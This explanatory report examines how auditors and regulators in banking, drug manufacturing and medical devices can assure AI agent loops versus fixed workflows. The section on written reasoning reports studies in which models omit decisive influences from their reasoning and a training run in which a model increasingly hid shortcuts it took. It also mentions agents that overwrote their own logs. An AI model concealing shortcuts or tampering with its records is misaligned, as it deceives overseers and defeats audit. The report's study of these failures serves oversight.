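
Rule-based checks work on an agent loop even though it has no complete path to align with. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) sets two conditions for a run to conform: the log contains every required operation and no forbidden one. An auditor can apply both to the agent's record, where the manager's review comes before the only settlement.

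The auditor still has to assess the agent's decision not to read the customer's earlier disputes. Suppose the bank's policy requires the agent to read them "if the claim looks unusual". The auditor has to decide whether 1,800 spent abroad looked unusual, given what the agent knew at the time. Comparable runs can help. If the agent read earlier disputes in 95% of similar cases, this run deserves a closer look. But if it never read them, all the runs may share the same fault, and comparing them won't reveal it.

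A program can compare every run of a fixed workflow with the prescribed path. Judging whether an agent's choices were reasonable takes a person time, so an auditor can examine only a sample of them. If 2% of runs contain an unreasonable choice, a random sample of 50 runs has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of those runs.

The fixed workflow's designers decided that it would never read earlier disputes. An auditor can criticise that decision too, but only has to do so once, because it applies to every claim.

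### Whether written reasoning fills the gap

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so an auditor might be able to read why the agent skipped the earlier disputes.

An auditor can sometimes check an agent's written reasoning against the log. If the agent wrote "this customer has no earlier disputes" without looking up the customer's history, the auditor can see that from the log. A stated motive, such as "the claim looks routine", is harder to use, because it helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that actually determined the action.

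In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, but the test shows that plausible reasoning can leave out a decisive influence.

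Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning.

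Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, say from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would conclude that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't show how often released models conceal shortcuts. But a bank that rents a model usually can't check whether its provider's training put similar pressure on the reasoning.

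Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. This control makes it less safe to assume that the reasoning text is an unedited by-product of the model's work, though it doesn't prove that the model is concealing anything.

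Some of a model's reasoning may never be written as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. The more a model relies on such internal computation, the less an auditor can learn from its written reasoning.

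When researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog investigate harmful behaviour, they treat the model's reasoning as one piece of evidence among several. They also look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed part of the set-up. A bank's auditor could similarly run the disputed claim many times with and without a sentence about an earlier dispute. If the agent read the customer's history far more often when the sentence was included, that would be better evidence of what influences the agent than its own explanation, though it still wouldn't show why the agent made its original choice.

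A model step inside a fixed workflow has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the model misreads an amount in a letter, its explanation for the misreading may also be wrong. But the step produces only three facts, so the auditor can find the error by comparing each one with the letter, without relying on the explanation.

### What the law requires of records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after release, and monitor its operation. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but doesn't name card disputes, so the bank's dispute system may fall outside these requirements.

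Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, as the aai-institute's *record keeping* guide points out, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. It also doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps, so an open agent loop with a good log could meet the logging requirement.

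The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing a fixed workflow with an agent would presumably count as a significant change.

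Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company guide to the Act. An auditor who arrives after a year would need logs kept for longer, which other laws may require. Bank examiners, for instance, have their own documentation requirements.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Its *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* applies where the people responsible for the records control access to the system. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that give the date and time of each entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information. The financial-agent experiments whose software overwrote its own logs would not have met this requirement.

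Unlike Article 12, the US rule covers the order of steps, requiring "operational system checks to enforce permitted sequencing of steps and events, as appropriate". A fixed workflow enforces the order in its ordinary code, but an agent would need something like the monitor in front of the settlement tool. The rule also requires checks that only authorised individuals can use the system, sign a record or alter one. A company that lets an agent change records must therefore decide whose authority the agent acts under.

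The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) says that the agency doesn't intend to enforce Part 11's audit-trail requirement while it re-examines the regulation. Companies must still follow other FDA rules that require them to document dates, times or the order of events. The agency intends to keep enforcing the checks on sequence and authority. For a company choosing between a fixed workflow and an open agent loop, those checks matter more than the audit trail, because either design can produce an audit trail.

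### Trace formats and their gaps

The AI Act does not specify what most logs must contain, so developers tend to rely on the formats their tools already produce. The most widely used is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. A trace is a collection of spans. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* uses such traces for conformance checking and notes that many organisations already collect them. Schabert and Peters computed all their measures from OpenTelemetry records of tool calls.

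OpenTelemetry also has conventions for language models and agents, with standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. In the 2025 versions, prompts, replies and tool inputs were optional, and software left them out by default because they can contain personal data. With those defaults, an auditor could see that the agent called the settlement tool at 10:42, but not the amount. Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find slow servers, but it doesn't help an auditor if the disputed claim isn't in it.

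Even with every option switched on, the conventions have no standard field for the policy clause that permitted a refund or the manager's approval behind it, and they don't protect the log against later changes. A bank can address these gaps itself, for example by storing the policy's version number and the approval's reference with each settlement, and by sending every record to storage that neither the agent nor its developers can alter.

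## Validation in drug manufacturing and medical devices

Makers of drugs and medical devices need documented evidence that a computer system does what its intended use requires, both before they start using it and for as long as they use it. They call this validation. They also need records of what the system did. Drug factories follow rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors can ask to see the validation evidence for any system that affects the quality of a medicine.

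### How a factory validates a computer system

Suppose a factory stores a vaccine at 2–8 °C and wants software that reads the temperature log and blocks shipment of any batch that got too warm. Validating this software takes six steps.

1. Intended use: the factory writes down that the software decides whether to hold a batch because of heat. Nobody may then rely on it to detect freezing.
2. Requirements: the software must hold any batch that has spent more than 30 minutes in total above 8 °C.
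3. Risk assessment: a missed hold could send spoiled vaccine to patients, while a needless hold only costs money, so most of the testing goes into missed holds.
4. Tests: testers write down the expected results first. Logs with 29, 30 and 31 minutes above the limit should give "ship", "ship" and "hold". If they can't write an expected result for a log with a gap from a failed sensor, a requirement is missing.
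5. Release: the quality unit, a department independent of production, reviews the results and signs an approval.
6. Change control: anyone who wants to replace a sensor, alter the limit or update the software files a request, and someone decides which tests to repeat.

Testers set the acceptance criteria beforehand because they could otherwise look at a wrong result and talk themselves into accepting it.

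*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an article in a pharmaceutical trade journal, describes the validated state as "a claim about continuity". A test from March is still evidence in June if the system is the same, or if change control has established that the differences don't matter. Validation doesn't require identical results every time. For example, potency tests that use living cells give slightly different readings each time, and drug makers validate them by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it.

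If the factory used a language model to read the night shift's notes about the cold store, the model could interpret the same note differently in June than in March, even though nobody had filed a change. The March tests would then provide only an estimate of how often the model misreads notes, and that estimate would hold only while the model and the kind of notes stayed the same.

### What the FDA relaxed

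Validation can produce a lot of paperwork, much of it for software that is unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) addresses this problem for software that medical device makers use in production and quality management. The nonbinding guidance replaced a version from September 2025. Manufacturers must still validate the software, but the FDA wants the burden to be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

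Manufacturers used to rely heavily on testing and other checks at every stage of development. The FDA now encourages them to focus on functions whose failure could compromise a device's safety or quality. They can use unscripted testing, in which a tester explores the software without following written steps. They can also draw on validation by suppliers and cloud providers, and on monitoring after release. *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that manufacturers can document this work digitally.

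The FDA applies the same framework to "automatic workflows" and artificial intelligence tools. The validation effort depends on the intended use and the harm a failure could cause, and a fixed sequence of steps doesn't by itself reduce the validation required.

A January 2025 draft from the agency covers AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions about drugs. As Drapeau explains, it proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined context of use, rather than validation of the model. The risk depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and on the consequences of a wrong decision. A model that summarises the temperature log for a pharmacist has little influence if the pharmacist also reads the log, but a lot if the pharmacist sees only the summary.

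### What the draft Annex 22 requires

European regulators took a stricter line in July 2025, when they published *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of inspectorates, worked on the text with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft covers AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

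To be in scope, a model must be static, meaning it doesn't learn from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft explicitly applies this to generative AI and large language models. Factories may use such models in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

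Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a language model by rewriting its low-level routines, so a factory could in principle run a static language model with deterministic output. The draft's reason for excluding language models wouldn't apply to that system, but the exclusion as worded covers all language models.

For models in scope, the controls follow the six steps of ordinary validation, with much more attention to test data. Suppose a factory trains a camera system to reject cracked vials. An expert on the process first describes the intended use, including common and rare variations in the vials, and divides the vials into subgroups, such as by type of crack. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria before testing, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the system replaces.

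Suppose human inspectors find 96% of cracked vials. The factory requires the system to match that rate and to find at least 90% of vials with hairline cracks. The test set contains 200 cracked vials, 20 of them with hairline cracks. The system finds 197 of the 200 (98.5%), but only 17 of the 20 with hairline cracks (85%). It fails because it misses too many hairline cracks, although its overall detection rate is higher than the inspectors'.

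The factory must also check which features of the image led to each decision. The draft suggests methods such as SHAP, which divides a model's score among the features using Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Suppose the system's rejection score is 0.1 with no information about a vial, 0.6 with only the length of a line in the glass, 0.2 with only the brightness, and 0.9 with both. Adding length raises the score by 0.5 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.6. Brightness contributes (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Together they account for the rise of 0.8. If brightness had contributed most, the reviewers might suspect that the system was responding to the lighting.

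Where applicable, the system should also log a confidence score for each decision, and the factory should consider marking vials with very low scores as "undecided". After release, the model, the system around it and the whole process come under change control, and staff monitor whether new vials still resemble those in the test set.

### Controls that a language model can't readily meet

Even without the explicit exclusion, Drapeau argues, a language model would have trouble with four of these controls.

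Test data must not have been used to develop the model. A factory that rents a model trained on a large part of the web can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that its test documents, or near copies, weren't in it. Drapeau calls the independence of test data unprovable for this reason. But the draft allows factories to collect test data after training, so a factory could test a model on incident reports that its staff wrote later. Those reports can't have been in the training data if the factory knows when training ended and the provider hasn't updated the model since. Near copies remain a problem, because a new report about a jammed conveyor belt may closely resemble one published years before.

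Feature explanations are harder to obtain. An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every combination of features, so two features need four scores and a 500-word report needs 2⁵⁰⁰ if each word is a feature. Software can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but a list of influential words wouldn't explain much about a long written answer. A factory could instead prompt the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may be as unfaithful as any other written reasoning.

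Confidence scores can be high for false statements, because the probability that a language model assigns to a token measures how likely that token is to come next in the text. An "undecided" result depends on the system detecting when it lacks the answer, which Drapeau says is "precisely the capability in question". The objection is weaker if the model only has to choose between "high", "medium" and "low" risk. If the provider discloses the probabilities, the factory could then compare the probability of each label with how often that label was right in tests, as it would for any classifier.

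Change control assumes that the factory controls the model, but only the provider controls a rented model. Drapeau writes that when the customer can't observe a change, the control becomes "a hope". A contract that requires notice of changes would help, as would running an open-weight model in-house.

The rule that a model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces is hard to apply to any kind of model. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured their own staff's error rate, so they don't know what rate the model has to match.

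### Fixed workflows under the draft

The six-page draft doesn't contain the word "agent". Its scope depends only on the properties of the model, not on whether code or the model chooses the next step.

Suppose the vaccine factory builds a fixed workflow in which a language model reads the night shift's notes and reports why the temperature rose. Code releases the batch if the reason is "faulty sensor" and holds it otherwise. Engineers can list both paths and prove that the code never releases a batch for any other reason. The draft still rules out the system, because the model's answer has a direct impact on whether spoiled vaccine reaches patients.

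Suppose a small, frozen classifier repeatedly picks the next laboratory test for a suspect batch until it has enough results. The scope section does not exclude this classifier, which controls the loop but always makes the same choice when it gets the same results.

| What the model is | Code chooses the next step | The model chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, identical outputs for identical inputs | In scope | In scope |
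| Language model | Excluded from critical use | Excluded from critical use |

The draft supports the premise that certifiers approve what a developer can specify, test and hold constant, but it applies that premise to the model. A developer could satisfy the draft with an open loop or fail it with a perfectly fixed workflow, so it doesn't support the claim that regulators favour fixed workflows as such.

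A fixed workflow can still help a factory meet the requirement to keep language models out of critical decisions. If the code sends the model's summary only to a screen where a qualified person reads it, an inspector can confirm this by reading the code. An agent with access to production records could influence a critical decision in many more ways. The factory could restrict the agent's tools to reading records and writing drafts, but it would have to show that the restriction works.

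### The workshop and the final text

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In its submission, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked regulators to allow generative and other probabilistic models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. Opposition to banning particular technologies outright was one of the most significant themes in the comments, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*.

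Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of inspectors, said in a Cell & Gene interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), that the people revising the draft have to decide whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and product quality, and by how well a manufacturer can reduce the risks, instead of by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions it put to experts, including how reliably guardrails can catch invented data, how they can stay effective when a provider updates the model, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. The first day was public. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations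 were to lead all six topics, so much of the expert input came from organisations whose members want to use the technology. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 4 November, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion of language models remained the published position. Drapeau thinks the workshop is a sign that EMA is reconsidering the exclusion, but acknowledges that this is a guess about how institutions behave.

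### Qualifying people instead of models

Drapeau's main argument is that the industry has always relied on staff, who give different answers to the same question and are not required to be deterministic. Companies give staff defined duties, train them, test whether they can do a particular job, monitor their work and make a named person accountable for each important decision. The industry calls this qualifying people, which means showing that they are fit for a defined use.

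Drapeau would qualify the person and the model together, much as factories already test sterile filling. In an aseptic process simulation, operators run the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes then grow in the liquid, the simulation has failed, whether the cause was the room, the equipment or someone's technique. A factory would likewise test whether a specific person, using a specific version of a system for a specific task, gets acceptable results. The qualification would apply only to that combination, so changing the person, the version or the task would require a new assessment.

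The test would have to use known kinds of failure. Drapeau suggests checking whether a reviewer can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. If a factory planted 30 altered facts in a set of reports, a reviewer who found all 30 could still be missing up to about 10% of such errors, by the rule of three.

The draft annex already sets a precedent for accepting evidence about people in place of some evidence about a model. If a factory tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. Language models would still be excluded from critical uses.

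How far the comparison with people holds depends on whether reviewers can see the errors. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes errors that reviewers couldn't see.

Bhandari's client used an AI tool to rate the risk of incidents at its factories, and the quality team approved every rating. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products and relied on words such as "sterile". Those words were missing at a packaging site, so it rated every incident there medium or low, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible by itself, and the pattern became visible only when Bhandari's review compared several months of ratings by site.

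Better training for the reviewers probably wouldn't have helped much, since no single report contained the evidence. Other controls in the draft might have helped. The draft lists geographical site as one way to divide test data into subgroups, and a test on the packaging site's reports would have exposed the problem before release. The client has since tightened its change control, so using the tool at a site it wasn't trained on now requires a formal assessment. An employee with the same blind spot would also have made mistakes, but probably at one site, whereas a company can install a faulty model at all of its sites on the same day.

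Drapeau accepts that reviewers see only a finished answer and tend to trust automated systems too much, but still thinks a person has to be accountable. An FDA warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), supports this view. The letter, dated 2 April, followed an inspection of a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. According to BioPharm International (2026), the company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA objected that the company hadn't reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance before using them, and cited the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

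The company had also skipped a step that the law requires before products go on sale. According to an ISPE blog post, it told the FDA that it didn't know about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The letter has a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI, which ISPE describes as unprecedented in FDA enforcement. But a lawyer cited in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency is against AI. The violation was the missing review, so a fixed workflow that generated the same documents and put them into use unread would have broken the same rule.

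### Software inside medical devices

The FDA's guidance on software assurance covers software that a manufacturer uses to make a device. Software that is part of a device, or is itself a device, comes under other rules. For this software, many manufacturers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. It covers planning, requirements, design, testing, release and maintenance, as well as the management of risks, versions and reported problems.

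The standard, first published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sorts software into three classes. Class A software can't contribute to injury, class B can contribute to a minor injury, and class C can contribute to serious injury or death. Higher classes need more documentation of the design and more testing of the software's parts. A part can have a lower class than the software around it if the manufacturer explains how the two are separated. This gives manufacturers a reason to isolate a language model from functions that could hurt someone, and a fixed workflow is one way to do so.

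IEC 62304 also covers "software of unknown provenance", which is software that the manufacturer didn't develop for the device or that lacks development records. A rented language model would presumably qualify. For the higher safety classes, the manufacturer has to state what it needs from such software and consider known faults in the version it uses, which is difficult if the provider changes the model without notice.

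Since December 2022, US law has partly addressed the problem of change by letting the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking for permission each time. For example, the maker of software that finds lung nodules in scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each update only if it still finds at least 94% of nodules in a fresh test set. The evidence for the old version doesn't have to apply to the new one, because the FDA has already agreed to how the manufacturer will produce new evidence. But the plan has to describe the changes beforehand, so it wouldn't cover an unannounced update to someone else's model that the device relies on.

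The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but doesn't set rules, discussed generative AI in devices in November 2024 and generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. Under the existing framework, the level of scrutiny depends on a device's intended use and risk. This makes open-ended devices difficult to assess, whether a fixed workflow or the model controls their steps, because a manufacturer can't choose representative tests until it has said what the device is for. An agent that orders medical tests, interprets the results and adjusts a patient's treatment would need a stated use for each function and evidence that it performs them safely in combination.

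## Model risk rules for banks

Model risk management is banking's counterpart to validation in drug manufacturing. Model risk is the risk of losses or bad decisions because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. The main text on managing it in the United States was SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted the guidance in 2017. The models it covered were mostly statistical formulas, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

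### How banks checked a model under SR 11-7

Suppose a bank uses a formula to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. It first enters the formula in an inventory, which records each model's purpose and enough detail to understand its risks. To do this, the bank must decide what counts as one model, which is easy for a formula with one purpose. A general-purpose agent is harder to list, because adding a few sentences to its prompt can let a system that handles card disputes also change customers' addresses.

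Reviewers then assess the formula's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. They might object that the data come only from years of low unemployment. If the bank rents a language model, reviewers can't examine its training data this way, whether it runs in a fixed workflow or an open agent loop.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the formula gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9.9, so 131 defaults would be about three standard deviations above the expected number. Either the formula is wrong or something, such as a factory closing, made many borrowers default together.

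This comparison requires an estimate and a later outcome to check it against. The agent in the card-dispute example produces a series of actions rather than an estimate. The bank will learn that some of its refunds were wrong when merchants contest them, but it may never hear from a customer who gave up after the agent's third request for a document. With the fixed workflow, the bank can at least compare the amount on each form with the amount in the letter.

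Monitoring repeats such checks after release, because customers, products and markets change. To do this, the bank must know what performance to expect. Finally, SR 11-7 required "effective challenge", in which experts criticise the model and can get it changed. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for people to act on them. They also need a stated purpose to judge the model against.

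Banks have applied SR 11-7 to simulations that draw thousands of random numbers, so randomness alone doesn't explain why generative AI is hard to validate, although an opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, describes the guidance as built for deterministic statistical models. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, gives better reasons why a bank can't fully validate generative AI: its behaviour changes after deployment, its inputs shift, and its users keep finding new applications for it. A fixed workflow for handling disputes removes most of the third difficulty, since customers can only use it to submit a dispute, but the model's behaviour can still change when its provider updates it.

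### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps all the practices above but gives banks more room to decide how thoroughly to apply them. For example, SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model's purpose, method and rate of change. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

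The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software if no such theory underlies their design or use. SR 11-7 had no explicit exclusion of this kind. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

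The guidance therefore covers neither ordinary rules nor open agent loops. It excludes rules because they make no estimate that could be wrong, and agents because the agencies consider the technology too new and changeable for these principles.

The agencies don't discuss fixed workflows that use a language model in one step. Their definitions suggest the following answers for four versions of the dispute system.

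| Version | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers fill in the form themselves, and code takes the three decisions | No | The process consists of deterministic rules |
| The same, plus a statistical score for the chance that a claim is fraudulent | The score is, if it is complex enough | It turns data into a quantitative estimate |
| A language model fills in the form from the letter, and code takes the three decisions | No | The reading step is generative AI, and the rest consists of rules |
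| A language model chooses the steps | No | The system is generative and agentic |

Adding a fraud score to plain rules brings part of the system under the guidance, but adding a language model doesn't. The guidance might also cover the limit for a manager's review if the bank had set it using a statistical model of its losses, because the rule would then be based on a theory. If the bank let the agent use the fraud score, the score would still be a covered model. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, so the bank would have reason to check the score again for this use.

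As with the European draft for drug factories, how the American guidance treats a system depends on the kind of model, not on who chooses the next step. But the American guidance bars nothing, and the agencies write in the same footnote that banks should use their existing risk management and governance to choose controls for any system it doesn't cover.

### Guidance without penalties

SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

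SR 11-7 was also formally guidance, but the first American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. The article approves of removing a framework that didn't fit language models but objects to the lack of a replacement, since examiners will keep asking questions. According to a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. At the time of the report, they were mostly gathering facts and hadn't required any specific practices.

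Even if fixed workflows are easier to assure, that advantage matters less when a supervisor asks for little of the evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), published two weeks after SR 26-2, tells examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk to a bank's safety and soundness. Examiners might have little interest in complete step records for small card refunds, although the bank could still need them for a dispute with a customer.

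The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the three agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, the law firm Goodwin wrote in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) that it expected more guidance, based on an OCC report on risks to banks.

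### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners, along with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 still covers other AI models. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term could therefore include a program that sorts customers' letters. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people.

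The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and most of its provisions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC prepared it with help from AI and plans to update it regularly.

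The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It suggests classifying risk by those consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A fixed workflow that pays refunds resembles the rules-based agent, so following written rules doesn't by itself justify a low risk rating.

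The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use:

- the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and the effect on customers and finances
- the system's autonomy, what it has permission to do, and which other systems it depends on or affects
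- the sensitivity of the data, the provenance of the system, and whether people can explain its results

Control over the sequence of steps isn't a separate factor, but it could count as part of autonomy and perhaps of "transfer of agency". A workflow and an agent that both settle small claims unsupervised have received the same amount of agency if that phrase refers only to authority over outcomes, but the agent has received more if it also covers the choice of steps. A bank could reasonably argue for either reading.

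The framework distinguishes two levels of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster explains that the choice can depend on the possible consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of work.

Under the framework, non-determinism is one of several reasons for a bank to adapt how often it validates a system, how much the validation covers and how independent the reviewers are. Other reasons include how fast the system changes and its reliance on models that someone else continuously updates. The range and rigour of testing may also depend on how material the use is. Unlike the European drug regulators' draft, the framework doesn't treat variable output as a reason to exclude a system.

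The OCC groups testing with documentation and auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit under the heading "Assurance". All four are meant to provide evidence that a system's controls still work. A bank could provide that evidence without predicting the steps an agent will take, for instance by showing that the monitor in front of the settlement tool still blocks large refunds that no manager has reviewed.

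### The card-dispute process under the framework

Suppose the bank applies the framework to both versions of its dispute system, and the agent version has such a monitor. The consequences of failure are almost the same, because both versions can refund the wrong person and the money is hard to recover. The agent has wider permissions, because it can read a customer's earlier disputes and choose when to write to the customer. The bank might therefore place the agent in a higher tier, but it couldn't justify a low tier for the workflow just because code controls the steps.

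In both versions, a manager reviews large claims before settlement, so there is a human in the loop. For small claims, the bank might want a human on the loop. If the system settles 1,200 of them in an eight-hour day, it settles one every 24 seconds, which is too fast for one person to read the letters and step in. The bank could hold all small refunds until the evening to give the reviewer time to stop suspicious ones. It would need this delay with either design.

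The designs differ more in the evidence that the bank could show an examiner.

| Evidence | Fixed workflow | Open agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The code and its eight possible sequences | The six tools, the data each can reach, the ten-call limit and the monitor's rules |
| Tests before release | A test of each sequence, and an error rate for reading letters | Repeated runs of whole cases, and attempts to get forbidden calls past the monitor |
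| Monitoring | A sample of forms compared with their letters | A sample of whole cases, plus counts of unusual sequences and refused calls |
| Response to a model update | Repeat the letter-reading tests | Repeat the whole-case tests |

The workflow's evidence costs the bank less to produce, and an examiner can check it faster. However, the agent's monitoring can reveal a change in the model's behaviour sooner. If the monitor usually blocks two calls a week but blocks forty in the week after an update, the bank knows at once that something has changed. The workflow's model can't request a forbidden step, so a change in how it reads letters might show up only in the next sample.

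Morrison Foerster note that monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. If the model misreads the amount in one letter out of 10,000, it is 99.99% accurate but makes 30 such errors a year across 300,000 claims. A sample of 500 forms would probably include none of them. A better control is to have code compare the amount on every form with the card transaction the bank has on file. The same check could run before the agent settles each claim.

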